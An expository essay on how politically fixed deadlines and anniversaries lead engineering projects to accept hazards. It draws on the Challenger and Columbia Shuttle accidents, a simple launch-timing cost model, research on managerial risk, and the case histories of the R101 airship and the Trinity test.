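# Political deadlines and anniversaries as causes of accepted hazards

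## What a politically fixed date is and how its effect can be judged

A politically fixed date is a deadline for a large engineering project that somebody set for reasons outside the engineering. For example, a government wants a rocket in orbit for a national holiday, a minister wants to fly to a conference in the new airship, or an agency has promised two launches a month. Most such dates pass without harm, but the exceptions have made them notorious. One exception was the Soviet R-16 missile that exploded on its pad in October 1960, two weeks before the anniversary of the Revolution.

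The date's share of the blame in such cases is hard to judge. It may have led people to accept dangers they would otherwise have refused, or it may only have coincided with the real causes, such as an immature design or managers who did not listen. A firm date also sometimes helps a project, because it makes people settle questions they would otherwise have left open.

### Forms of date

Nobody can move an anniversary, but a project that misses one can usually aim for the next. A summit or conference happens once, and a leader wants the project finished while the other leaders are present. A public pledge binds the person who made it and may leave years of slack, as John F. Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s did.

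A promised rate of output has no fixed date. In 1985, when NASA flew nine Space Shuttle missions, it published a projection of 24 a year by 1990. After the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that commitments to customers had turned into a requirement to launch a certain number of flights each year, on time. A rate is in one way worse than a holiday, because the pressure doesn't end when a date passes, and each late flight leaves less time to prepare the next. The end of a plan period, as in Soviet industry, falls between the two. Managers answer for the total on the last day of the month or year, and then the count starts again.

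Physical windows differ from political dates because nature or the hardware sets them. Planets may line up for only a few weeks, for example, and a fuelled rocket can stand for only a limited time. Engineers also set dates for themselves. Shuttle planners named a flight's orbiter, main payloads and launch date 15 months before launch, agreed the hardware and software design at 7.7 months, and settled the crew's timeline at five. They needed these "freeze points" because one group's output was the next group's input. Such a date can be as strict as a political one, but it is set to meet the needs of the work, and the engineers can move it when the work changes.

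Two Shuttle flights planned for May 1986 faced several kinds of deadline at once. Challenger was to launch the solar probe Ulysses on 15 May, and Atlantis was to launch the Jupiter probe Galileo on 20 May. Each probe would sit on a Centaur, a thin-walled upper stage holding more than 16 tonnes of liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Both probes had to leave while Jupiter was in the right position. The engineering paper *Killing "Death Star"* records that Congress had also mandated in 1982 that they go by May 1986. Both flights also counted towards the 15 that NASA had scheduled for the year.

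Missing the planetary launch window, which looks like the one hard constraint here, meant waiting 13 months for the next one. AmericaSpace's *Two Shuttles, Two Launches, One Planet…and a Five-Day Goal* (2012) puts the cost of waiting until June 1987 at more than $50 million. Galileo and Ulysses eventually launched in October 1989 and October 1990, on a weaker and safer booster.

### Hazard, margin, pressure and waiver

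Suppose a school has told parents that its new climbing frame will open at the summer fair on 20 June. The builder expects to finish on the 10th, which leaves ten days of schedule margin, the spare time between the expected finish and the deadline. Rain delays the digging, and the builder pours the concrete footings on the 15th. The specification requires seven days of curing before anyone puts weight on them, but by the fair they will have had five. The head teacher rings every morning to check on progress. This is schedule pressure, the push on people to keep a date. The builder would also be under schedule pressure if she never rang but he knew that his bonus depended on the date. The school's safety officer signs a waiver, which is formal permission to go ahead without meeting a safety requirement, so that the frame can open before the footings have cured for seven days.

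When the children climb up, the young concrete is an accepted hazard, meaning a danger that those in charge knew about, or chose not to look into, before going ahead. If the builder had offered to test a sample of the concrete and the head had said there was no time, she would still have accepted the hazard without knowing that the footings were weak.

NASA defined "accepted risk" more narrowly, in wording quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), as a threat that people knew and understood, could not completely eliminate, and considered unlikely to recur. In practice it used the term more loosely. In 1992 a piece of insulating foam came off a Shuttle's fuel tank, and the orbiter landed with the largest patch of tile damage in the programme's history. One NASA office closed the matter as an "accepted flight risk", while another closed it as "not considered a flight or safety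 issue". Neither had established what damage the foam could do. In 2003 foam from the same fitting struck Columbia, which led to the loss of the orbiter and its crew.

Waivers also need careful interpretation, because they sound worse than they are. NASA's software engineering handbook defines a waiver as a documented authorization that intentionally releases a project from a requirement already under formal control. Under NASA's general safety rules, *NPR 8715.3E*, asking for such relief is "both an expected and accepted part" of setting requirements properly. A member of the Columbia board told TIME that many of the shuttle's waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. Columbia flew with 1,672 waivers on critical systems, twice as many as Challenger, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. But when NASA later cleared out the list, a senior manager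 described the removed waivers as clutter and out-of-date paperwork.

So a count of waivers is a poor measure of danger. Waivers and omitted fixes are better evidence when people accept them because the date leaves no time for anything else. The Centaur is close to a pure example. NASA planned safety improvements for a later military version of the stage but, in the rush to meet the May 1986 date, did not approve them for the first two. After Challenger, it set aside more than $75 million to add them. The Rogers Commission concluded that "we will never know" whether the safety reviewers would have let the original two fly.

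### Why blame is hard to assign

The climbing frame will probably hold, the head will decide that the builder was fussing, and nobody will write a report on the concrete. Accident researchers therefore work from a biased sample, because hardly anybody investigates rushed projects that succeed, while investigators go through a disaster memo by memo.

Accident files alone cannot show whether schedule pressure makes accidents more likely. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that investigators find schedule pressure in nine of an industry's ten launch accidents. If 900 of 1,000 uneventful launches ran under the same pressure, the accident rate is just under 1 percent with or without it, so pressure does not explain the accidents. If only 300 of the 1,000 did, the rate is 2.9 percent with pressure and 0.14 percent without, a twentyfold difference.

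Uneventful cases are also hard to count afterwards. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA knew of four occasions on which foam had come off the same fitting. The Board made the agency review its old film, which revealed two more, from 1992 and 1994, on flights that had landed safely. Five of the seven known cases, including the last flight, happened on Columbia. The Board decided this was probably because Columbia's fitting had been photographed more often, though it had at first looked like a pattern NASA should have spotted. NASA had pictures of the fitting from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but from only 14 of Discovery's 30.

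Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers also draw the wrong lesson from luck, because they judge a near miss as a success and so feel safer after it. The luck can be considerable, as it was for the first Shuttle crew, who returned safely. In 1982 a contractor estimated the chance of losing a Shuttle at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report a much later analysis that used the lessons of the two Shuttle accidents and put the risk to the crew on the first flight at about 1 in 12.

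Hindsight is another difficulty, because warnings seem clearer once a disaster has happened. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of work since the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, describes people who don't notice how much learning an outcome has changed their view, so the event seems more likely than it did beforehand. The effect is well known, but the laboratory evidence for it is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The pooled effect was only 0.12. Both failures dealt with depressive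 symptoms and report their results in almost the same sentence, so they may well be one experiment written up twice.

Whatever the size of the bias, documents written before the outcome was known are the best protection against it, and they exist for some launches. Three months before the Shuttle Discovery was due to fly in 2006, *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* reported that NASA was hurrying to finish its space station by 2010 and had once again delivered a redesigned fuel tank before completing the tests on it. Discovery flew and landed safely, but the article would now be famous as a warning if it had not.

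Witnesses have reasons to slant their accounts. A subordinate can excuse bad work by pointing to orders, and a superior can deny having given any. After Challenger, everyone with a key part in the launch decision testified under oath that no outside pressure had reached them, and the Rogers Commission accepted this. But the Commission also found that the promised flight rate had strained the workforce, with numerous contract employees working 72 hours a week or longer. Both findings can be true, because a schedule can shape the work for a year without anyone outside intervening in the launch decision.

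Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the Columbia inquiry, found the same split between managers and workers. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes him as saying that every manager, "to a person", denied schedule pressure, while every ordinary worker reported a lot of it. Some of the managers were perhaps protecting themselves, but a manager who passes a date down the line may sincerely see it as encouragement. In January 1984, technicians at General Dynamics, which built the Centaur, received free 28-month calendars that ended in May 1986. The calendars could be seen as a way to build morale or as pressure. In SpaceRef's transcript of a Columbia board press conference, one member speaks of a line between building morale and "another subtle form of pressure" but does not say where that line is.

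The last difficulty is that the fault that causes a disaster is often not the one people were arguing about. Rick Hauck, who was to command the Ulysses flight, objected to thin margins in the helium system that worked the Centaur's emergency dump valves, but a review board turned him down. John Fabian had already left the Galileo crew, partly because he thought NASA was putting commercial respectability ahead of safety. He had watched a technician climb onto the Centaur with an untethered wrench in his back pocket. On the morning of 28 January 1986, Hauck's crew was in a meeting about how to vent the Centaur's propellants in an emergency. That same morning, a seal failed in one of Challenger's solid-fuel boosters and destroyed the shuttle, which was not carrying a Centaur. Engineers had worried about that seal as well, but a strained programme produces so many warnings that a historian can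 usually find one that fits the accident.

This does not rule out the date as a cause, because hurry can let through faults that nobody identified. Benjamin and colleagues offer rough figures, based mostly on the early failures of launch vehicles. For a new system developed under mild time pressure, they suggest that hidden risk about equals known risk. They put it at four times the known risk under significant pressure, where cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, and at up to nine times under extreme pressure. On the middle figure, a calculated 1-in-500 chance of loss becomes 1 in 100 once the hidden risk is added. But their categories also differ in the novelty of the design and the style of management, and most rest on the record of a single vehicle, so time pressure might explain most of the difference in hidden risk or rather little of it.

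### Four questions to put to a case

Whether a date is politically fixed depends on who set it and whether it could move, and the answer can change while a project runs. After NASA cut the Shuttle to four flights a year in the early 2000s, the programme office estimated that it could launch Node 2, a module for the space station, by 19 February 2004. But the White House and Congress had put NASA on probation over the station's costs, and the agency's new leaders came to see an on-time launch as an endorsement of their approach, so the estimate became something like a pledge. A launch that falls on a symbolic date is weak evidence that the date was politically fixed. Discovery's 2006 flight left on 4 July, American Independence Day, because weather had stopped two earlier attempts.

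Judging a fixed date's effect requires establishing what hazard was known and who knew of it, because information held by an organisation may not reach the person who needs it. The Shuttle that landed ten days before Challenger's last launch had badly damaged brakes, and Challenger was due to land on a Florida runway where NASA had suspended landings after an earlier brake problem. An inspection had found the severe damage before Challenger launched, but the manager responsible for brakes first heard of any damage the day before launch and learned how bad it was two days after the accident. The brakes played no part in the disaster.

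It also matters which check somebody dropped, shortened or overruled, because a date's effect is clearest there. The helium objection was plainly overruled. A check can also be shortened without anyone deciding to shorten it. By January 1986, for example, forecasts showed that later crews would have significantly less simulator time than they wanted.

Judging a date's effect also means asking whether waiting would have revealed the fault. If the climbing frame failed because of a bad weld that nobody planned to inspect, two more days of curing would not have saved anyone. NASA had more than twenty years of flights to learn what foam could do to an orbiter, but its engineers and managers seem to have worried less with each safe landing. Delay helps when people use it to look for faults. In early February 1986, with the Shuttles grounded, the safety office at Kennedy Space Center refused to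 approve the next step in the Centaur's processing, citing "insufficient verification of hazard controls". The Centaur had hardly changed in the few days since the grounding, but the rush to launch it had stopped.

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Orders, diaries and minutes written at the time can show who moved a date and who objected, but a single case provides no comparison. Accident inquiries can question witnesses under oath and examine the wreckage, but they start from a disaster and so miss the rushed projects that went well. Economic records of plan deadlines cover thousands of enterprises, including the safe ones, but usually measure output much better than injuries. Researchers can use statistics to compare the weeks before a deadline with other weeks, but they struggle to separate the effect of haste from that of the amount of work going on. Experimenters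 can isolate a cause by assigning deadlines at random, but their volunteers have little to lose. Reports from current programmes, whether on reactors, rockets or AI models, are free of hindsight because nobody yet knows the outcome, but for the same reason they cannot settle whether a hazard was serious. A formal model can establish when a sensible person would take more risk as a date approaches, but only the other evidence can show whether real managers are ever in that position.

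## Theory: how a fixed date changes a decision about risk

### A launch date in numbers

Suppose a new rocket has a 20 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw. Each week of testing removes roughly a tenth of the danger that remains, so after t weeks the chance of an accident is 0.2e^(−0.1t). An accident would cost 1,000 units, counting the crew, the vehicle and everything else in one currency, and each week of delay costs 2. The expected cost of launching after t weeks is therefore

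200e^(−0.1t) + 2t

Early testing saves more than it costs. Even in the eleventh week, testing costs 2 units and reduces the expected cost of an accident by 7. The weekly saving keeps shrinking, and it equals the weekly cost of testing when 20e^(−0.1t) = 2, at t = 10 ln 10, or about week 23. A launch then carries a 2 percent risk and costs about 66 units in total, 20 for the possible accident and 46 for the waiting.

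Now a minister promises the launch for a national holiday in week 10. On that day the risk is 7.4 percent and the expected cost is about 94 units, roughly 28 more than on the best date. But whoever gives the order may also face a penalty for missing the holiday, such as a smaller budget or a lost post. If that penalty is above 28 units, launching early is rational for that person, even if they take the danger seriously and estimate it correctly. Whether it is good for anyone else depends on the penalty. Launching early to prevent the programme's cancellation would spare many people harm, but if it only prevents a minister's embarrassment, the crew runs an extra 5.4 percentage points of risk mainly for the minister's benefit.

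Other dates need other penalties:

| Promised date | Risk at launch | Expected cost | Penalty that justifies keeping the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 5 | 12.1% | 131 | above 65 |
| Week 10 | 7.4% | 94 | above 28 |
| Week 15 | 4.5% | 75 | above 9 |
| Week 20 | 2.7% | 67 | above 1 |

As the last row shows, a date only three weeks too early adds almost nothing to the overall cost, so a trivial penalty is enough to make people keep it, even though the risk is a third higher than at week 23. A date later than week 23 does no harm, because the team can launch when it is ready. But if the ceremony obliges everyone to wait until week 30, they spend 4 units more and halve the risk.

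### What changes the answer

The person who decides may bear only part of the loss from an accident. Someone who bears half of it, but all of the loss from delay, prefers to launch in week 16, at a 4 percent risk, even without a holiday, and a penalty of 5 is then enough to justify launching in week 10. Someone who bears a quarter would launch in week 9, at an 8 percent risk, even without a fixed date, so an inquiry might well mistakenly blame a holiday the following week.

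The penalty for missing a date can also grow with the delay. If each week past the holiday adds 2 units, the best launch is again in week 16, by which time the penalty has reached about 12. A single penalty of 12 would not have moved the launch from week 23. A one-off penalty has no effect until it crosses the threshold, when it brings the launch all the way forward to week 10, and it gives no further reason to hurry once the holiday has passed. A weekly penalty always has some effect and continues to have it after the holiday, like the pressure of a promised flight rate.

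Software companies face a similar choice when deciding when to release a program. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a solution that S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows published in 1988. Let f be the cost of another day's testing, c the extra cost of fixing a bug after release, and μ the rate at which testers find each bug. The testers should stop as soon as the number of bugs found after t days is no more than (f/c)(e^(μt) − 1)/μ. Finding many bugs is therefore a reason to keep testing. At the stopping point, the expected number of bugs left is f/(cμ). With the rocket's figures, this is 2/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.02, the same 2 percent as before.

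The original 20 percent does not appear in that formula, so a rocket that starts with twice the risk should still fly at 2 percent, but seven weeks later. If the date stays at week 23, it flies at 4 percent. Probably the most important effect of a fixed date is that when bad news arrives, engineers can't take more time to reduce the added risk, so the rocket launches with it.

Chang (2004), in *A Sequential Software Release Policy*, records that other researchers had added a scheduled delivery time to the problem in 1984 and a minimum reliability in 1985. With such a minimum, a rule against flying when the risk exceeds 2 percent would forbid the week-10 launch whatever the penalty, and a waiver would allow it again. Chang also shows that the release time is sensitive to the cost of testing. In an example using published failure data, cutting that cost to a tenth moved the release from before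 the seventh failure to just before the 53rd.

Managers who cannot move the date can add people. If doubling the number of testers doubles the rate at which the danger falls, the week-10 risk is 2.7 percent and the expected cost is 47, which is better than waiting if the new testers cost less than 19. If they need five weeks to learn the rocket, the risk is 4.5 percent and the advantage almost disappears. Adding people does not help when the work simply takes time, as with the curing of the concrete under the climbing frame.

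Cutting the scope of the design can work better. Suppose the designers leave out the riskiest novelties, so the initial chance of a fatal flaw is 10 percent. The risk at week 10 is then 3.7 percent and the cost is 57, which is better than waiting if the lost features were worth less than 9. Cutting the scope of the tests instead has the same effect as launching early.

All these figures assume that testing would eventually have found the flaw. If no test in the programme can detect half of the original danger, the best time to launch is week 16, at a risk of 12 percent, and launching in week 10 raises the risk only to 13.7 percent. Most accidents would then have little to do with the date. The calculation also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, whereas *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* points out that fixing one bug often creates others.

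### How managers treat a target

A launch director in the model compares 7.4 percent with 2 percent and multiplies. The organisation theorists James March and Zur Shapira doubted that executives do this. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), they concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability, and that much depends on how managers focus on critical performance targets. A director who regards both percentages as "small" will see no benefit in a thirteen-week delay, and will launch on the holiday even if missing it would do no harm.

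March and Shapira later proposed that managers' attention moves between two reference points, the target and survival. Managers slightly short of a target look for ways to reach it and take more risk as the gap widens. When they start to worry about survival, they become cautious and rigid. An older survey of 224 managers, *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, fits this quite well. With returns below target, 71 percent preferred the riskier option so long as no loss could ruin them. Of the 75 managers who were shown ruinous losses, 64 percent switched to caution.

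A nearby deadline may produce caution. Lehman, Hahn and colleagues (2011) argued in *The Dynamics of the Performance–Risk Relationship Within a Performance Period* that as time runs out, people who are behind give up on the target and think about survival. They tested this on 22,603 decisions in American football, where a team on its fourth attempt to advance can kick the ball away or gamble on keeping it. Teams gambled about one time in ten and succeeded in 46 percent of those attempts. The results supported their theory that appetite for risk peaks at a moderate deficit and falls beyond it, more sharply near the end of the game.

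The implications for a launch are unclear. A football team that is losing badly still has another game next week, so applying the theory to football required treating survival as a matter of reputation. For a launch director, the theory predicts caution as the date approaches if an accident would end the programme, but it can predict a gamble if missing the date would end it, because the programme must then launch to survive.

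### How a group moves toward danger

In the decisions described so far, one person chooses at one moment. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that most large accidents have no such moment. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Managers push people away from the economic edge, and people drift away from the workload edge by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements lead toward the safety edge, with small daily variations. If a step over that edge is irreversible, an accident may follow.

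Backup protections make the drift harder to see. Suppose three departments each inspect a part, and each independently misses one fault in ten. Together they miss one in 1,000. If a busy department drops its inspection, one fault in 100 gets through, and nobody notices because the other two departments still catch nearly everything. If a second department drops its inspection for the same reason, one in ten gets through. Rasmussen saw this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people dealing with ship design, cargo, passengers and timetables had each made sensible local savings. He thought that without the final slip, some other slip would very likely have caused an accident later. The idea is close to normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for a group coming to treat repeated departures from its own standards as normal.

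Rasmussen wrote about permanent commercial pressure, so his account suits a promised flight rate better than a single holiday, which would increase the pressure only for a while. He based it largely on disasters, and it has no numbers for measuring the pressure. His remedy is still relevant to schedules. He expected people to use up any extra safety margin, so he preferred to show them exactly where the danger begins.

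People may carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense even when the danger is in plain view, which researchers call plan continuation. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, looked at 37 airline accidents in which US investigators had blamed the crew's behaviour, 25 of which involved tactical decision errors. A common error was to continue with a plan, such as a landing, when conditions suggested doing something else. They suggested four contributing factors: ambiguous signs, underestimated risk, goals that conflicted with safety, and a failure to think through the consequences.

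Ambiguity is the factor most relevant to fixed dates. Diverting a flight costs money and must be justified, while continuing needs no justification, so a crew with unclear evidence tends to continue. A public launch date puts engineers in a similar position, because they have to show that the rocket is unsafe instead of showing that it is safe, as they otherwise would. Orasanu and Martin studied only flights that ended badly, and left open whether anyone could identify the same errors in flights that landed normally.

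The person deciding may also have false information. At a large American defence contractor, the leaders of project teams called their weekly meeting "the liars' club". *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) reports that everyone hid how late their part was, hoping that somebody else would have to admit a delay first, so that the schedule would slip and the rest could catch up without taking the blame. Suppliers were also reluctant to admit that parts would be late. *Winning the game of schedule chicken* (Neckowicz, 2011) describes the same contest at an earlier stage, when teams promise impossible dates because they assume that the other teams' dates are even less realistic.

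Ford and Sterman treat the liar's club as a prisoner's dilemma in which the harm comes from managers cooperating to stay silent. Silence protects each manager, and because the same people will work together again, anyone who exposes a colleague can expect retaliation. Ford and Sterman simulated a chip project with a 39-week plan, once with complete honesty and once with staff in three of the four phases hiding every fault they knew about. Concealment made progress look faster for most of the original schedule, but the project finished 15 weeks later than the honest version, and the share of work that reached the customer with errors rose from under 1 percent to 6.8 percent. These results are simulated, though Ford and Sterman fitted the model to a real project by assuming that staff hid half the faults they found. If the rocket's testers hid half of theirs, ten weeks of testing would reduce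 the risk only as much as five weeks of honest testing, and the director would approve a 12 percent risk believing it was 7.4 percent.

### The case for deadlines

A project with no deadline can launch too late. If the engineers keep testing until week 46, the risk falls to 0.2 percent, but the total cost is about 94, the same as for the rushed launch in week 10. Engineers who would bear the full cost of an accident but only a tenth of the cost of delay would rationally choose week 46. A deadline makes them bear more of the cost of delay, and a holiday that happens to fall near week 23 does this as well as a calculated date.

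Deadlines also prompt people to review their plans. Connie Gersick, whose research Lehman and colleagues review, found that project groups become acutely aware of a deadline around the midpoint, take stock and change how they work. Halfway through a 10-week project, a team still has time to add testers or remove a troublesome feature. A team with no end date has no midpoint to prompt that discussion. However, this research concerns attention and pace rather than risk, and a group that takes stock may decide to drop a test.

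The strongest safety argument for a fixed date is that it can make designers freeze the design. Suppose the designers keep improving the rocket, and their changes add one percentage point of danger each week while the testers remove a tenth of the existing danger. The risk settles at 10 percent, however long testing lasts. A frozen design that flies in week 10 has a risk of 7.4 percent, which is lower than the constantly changing design would ever reach. *Terminal Descent* (Johnstone, 2025), a paper on why large, technically complex projects run late and over cost, similarly argues that large or frequent changes start a cycle of rework and worsening performance that is hard to escape. A date helps only if managers use it to stop changes early, because a late rush of changes adds danger and leaves testers little time to remove it.

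Builders may also promise a date to keep their funding, because a sponsor who sees no end to a project may stop paying for it. Suppose the rocket is worth 300 units to its builders and they face a 1 percent chance each week of losing their funds. Each week of testing then adds roughly 3 units to their expected loss, and their best launch date moves up to week 14, at a 5 percent risk. If a promise to fly in week 23 secures the budget until then, they can wait, and the date has made the launch safer. But the promise works because breaking it would be expensive. The sponsor who guarantees the money until week 23 may withdraw it in week 24. If the testers find something serious in week 22, the threat of losing the money is a penalty that makes an unsafe launch rational.

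A common date also lets many teams work at once. Without one, each supplier has a reason to put other customers first, because it gains nothing by finishing early if the launch has to wait for the slowest. A date set from outside has the further advantage that the teams cannot negotiate it among themselves. Members of a liars' club stay silent about their delays partly because they hope another team will confess first and give them more time. If everybody knows that the date will not move, they lose that hope, but they still fear blame and may fear it more.

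But coordination requires spare time in the schedule. If ten suppliers each have a 90 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all ten are ready is only 35 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, each supplier needs about a 99 percent chance. So if a politician announces the earliest date by which every supplier says it will probably be ready, at least one usually won't be, and someone will have to decide in the last week whether to fly anyway.

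## Case records: R101, Trinity and dates set by conferences

In the first days of October 1930, the people in charge of the British airship R101 had to decide whether it should leave for India before important trials were done. Lord Thomson, the Air Minister, wanted to make the flight and be back in London by 20 October for the Imperial Conference, a meeting of the governments of Britain and its dominions. R101 left Cardington, in Bedfordshire, on the evening of 4 October without completing the trials, and hit the ground in northern France seven and a half hours later. The crash and the hydrogen fire killed 48 of the 54 people on board, including Thomson.

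### How R101 ran out of time

The Air Ministry planned R101 and a sister ship, R100, in 1924 to link Britain with India, Canada and the rest of the Empire. Airships Online's *R.101* gives an original completion date of 1927, but R101 first flew in October 1929, and it was too heavy. The designers had expected about 47 tons of lift for fuel, crew and passengers, but the ship had only 35.

After the second flight, Thomson said he hoped to travel to India in the parliamentary recess after Christmas, if everything was ready. *The R.101 story* (Davison, 2015) quotes him as adding that the policy was "safety first" and "safety second". Christmas passed without a voyage, and the engineers kept looking for more lift. They let the gasbags expand further, which made them rub against the girders, and later inserted a 45-foot section that held another 500,000 cubic feet of hydrogen. *Flight Testing the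 Titanic* (Gratton, 2014) notes that work on the new section started late because of a political demand to show the ship at the Royal Air Force display at Hendon.

Unlike a parliamentary recess, this conference would not come round again. Thomson agreed to the delay for alterations as long as R101 was ready by the last week of September. *Denial of Undue Haste*, a cable in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past, reproduces his minute, in which he insisted on keeping to the programme "as I have made my plans accordingly".

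R101 was originally due to leave at midnight on 26 September and return on the evening of 11 October, after four days in Karachi. That left nine days before Thomson was due at the conference. Bad weather kept the rebuilt ship in its shed until 1 October. If it left on 4 October and took the same fifteen days, it would return on the 19th, about one day before he was due. Waiting two days for better weather would have meant cutting short the stay in Karachi or finding Thomson another way home.

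### Trials and airworthiness papers

R101's captain, Carmichael Irwin, wanted a 24-hour flight with long periods at high speed, followed by a full inspection of the structure in the shed. The flight lasted 16 hours and 51 minutes, and the inspection did not take place. An oil cooler failed, so the crew never ran all five engines at full speed. Irwin's superiors then wanted to refuel and leave at once, and he had to insist on 24 hours for the crew to rest and prepare.

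Air Vice-Marshal Hugh Dowding, who had taken charge of the Air Ministry's research and supply a month earlier, was on board during the trial. Davison reports an allegation that it ended early so that he could attend a meeting. Dowding denied cutting it short out of haste. According to Papers Past, he told the inquiry that he had instructed Reginald Colmore, the director of airship development, to carry out the full-power trials soon after the airship left for India, and that it could turn back if they went badly. The most demanding test of the rebuilt airship was therefore to take place on the voyage, with the minister on board. Philip Teed, an engineer who had worked on both airships, later wrote that the trial on 1 October was "no proof whatever" that R101 could fly fast for long in rough weather.

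On 3 July Frederick McWade, the government inspector at Cardington, warned the Air Ministry that R101's gasbags were rubbing on bolts and pins at thousands of points and already had many holes. The engineers were wrapping the projections in cloth. McWade thought this acceptable for isolated spots but not for a whole ship, and said he could not recommend renewing the permit to fly, which expired on 19 July. Colmore replied that padding was satisfactory, and he and Dowding's predecessor, Sir John Higgins, overruled McWade.

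Sir Sefton Brancker, the director of civil aviation, issued the certificate of airworthiness on 2 October, the day the trial flight ended. He had advised more testing before the flight to India, and he died in the crash. At the inquiry McWade accepted that the padding had been quite satisfactory by October, but the bags still pressed against the girders. When the chairman asked whether he would have granted the certificate, McWade said he was afraid he would not, according to the report in Papers Past.

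In the structural check, Leonard Bairstow, a professor of aviation, was satisfied that the lengthened ship met the special requirements for airships. But after the crash he was surprised by how far its actual loads differed from those of the original design. Papers Past's *Inquiry Resumed* quotes Sir William Jowitt, the government's lawyer, as telling the court that Bairstow had reported on the airship "as he thought it was, not as in fact it was".

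### What the inquiry made of the hurry

Thomson had also told Colmore not to let a minister's "natural anxiety to get off quickly" sway his judgment, and that there was to be "no rush on my account", according to minutes of an Air Ministry meeting reported in Papers Past. These assurances count in his favour, but his officials had to weigh them against the earlier order to keep to the programme. Higgins conceded that the order might have speeded up the preparations, but said the favourable reports on the trial would have satisfied him anyway.

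Ralph Booth, the captain of R100, disagreed. He thought officials would have demanded more trials if the conference had not been sitting, and that it had "biased" their agreement to the departure, according to Papers Past. In Papers Past's copy of another newspaper the word is "based", which would make the charge stronger. Gratton describes how concerns at Cardington were weakened at each level of management, so that Thomson heard at most a mild worry. Most of the managers who passed on the softened warnings were on board, so if they did it to please Thomson, they were risking their own lives too. Maurice Dean, then a young official at the Air Ministry, recalled in 1977 that safety was "the one thing no one worried about".

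Simon, Moore-Brabazon and Inglis (1931), in *Report of the R. 101 inquiry*, concluded that the airship would not have started on the evening of 4 October if "reasons of public policy" had not made doing so seem highly desirable. They attributed the crash itself to a large loss of gas from one or more of the forward bags, probably after the cover near the bow tore. According to Papers Past's summary of their findings, the weather contributed but could not alone explain the accident.

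Moore-Brabazon's own notes, which Davison prints, were harsher than the published report. Under "Blame" he put first the "subordination of technical problems to political pressure". He also wrote that the Air Council, which ran the ministry, needed somebody strong enough to veto a project that was politically desirable but technically unready. Teed thought the published report was not severe on anyone. Thomson, Colmore, Irwin and the chief designer were all dead, so the court could reconstruct their decision only from papers and what they had told others.

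### Whether waiting would have saved R101

Waiting a day would have avoided much of the storm, which Davison calls the worst weather any British rigid airship had met over land. He thinks the senior flying officer could have turned back soon after take-off and waited 12 or 24 hours. Nobody on board seems to have felt in danger. The National Archives' *Extract from the Report of the R.101 Inquiry* (1931) records that the captain visited the smoking room at about one in the morning and mentioned only that the rear engine was running well. The watch changed normally at two, and the ship went into its first dive within minutes.

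A longer wait would have allowed Irwin's inspection, which might have found the fault. Most experts think the split began in the upper part of the forward cover, which the engineers had not replaced during the refit. The engineers knew that other parts were weak. On 24 September the chief designer, Vincent Richmond, had discovered that a rubber adhesive was weakening the cover, and he ordered reinforcing strips.

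With still more time, the engineers could have fixed a leak in the gas valves, which opened slightly when the ship rolled. Thomas Cave-Browne-Cave, who was responsible for R101's engines, wrote in 1966 that they would have fitted a simple balance weight "if time had been available". The date clearly prevented this safety fix, but the leak probably did not cause the crash. A Cardington designer calculated after the crash that leakage through the valves as the ship rolled could have reduced lift by 7.9 tons at worst, and by about 2.6 tons on more realistic assumptions. The National Physical Laboratory thought it would take a loss of 13 tons to cause the final dive.

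R100's flight to Montreal and back that summer was a similar gamble that succeeded, and R101's supporters could cite it as proof that long flights were possible. The novelist Nevil Shute Norway, who had worked on R100's calculations, wrote in 1933 that neither airship should have attempted a long flight at that stage, and that his own team "got away with it". However, R100's flight was less rushed, because R100 had gone through contractual trials that R101 never faced.

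### The date of the Trinity test

In 1945 President Harry Truman changed the date of a conference to suit Trinity, the first test of a nuclear weapon, in the New Mexico desert. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory trusted their uranium bomb enough to use it untested. But most of them would not send their plutonium bomb into combat without a test, because it relied on explosives to squeeze a core evenly from all sides.

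The first target for the Trinity test was 4 July, but by June the scientists were considering dates between 13 and 23 July. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, gives 13 July as the working date for most of June (*Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*, 1976). On 30 June each division leader named the earliest date their work could be ready, and the planning committee moved the test to 16 July.

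Truman had meanwhile postponed his meeting with Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin at Potsdam, near Berlin, until the middle of July, which later became the deadline for the test. His Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, noted in his diary that Truman told him on 6 June that he had postponed the meeting to give the project more time.

General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, then ordered the test for the 16th. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) links the order to Potsdam, because Truman needed to know whether he had the weapon before he negotiated with Stalin. Groves gave his reasons in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He expected the result to affect the ultimatum the Allies would send to Japan from Potsdam. He also thought each day's delay could prolong the war by a day, since a later ultimatum would mean a later Japanese answer and a later attack. His technical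 reason was that the bomb might misfire if damp got into its wiring while it waited on the tower.

Jack Hubbard, the project's chief meteorologist, preferred 18 to 21 July. In 1970 Groves was still complaining that Hubbard had failed to make a sound prediction, which seems unfair because Hubbard had asked for different days.

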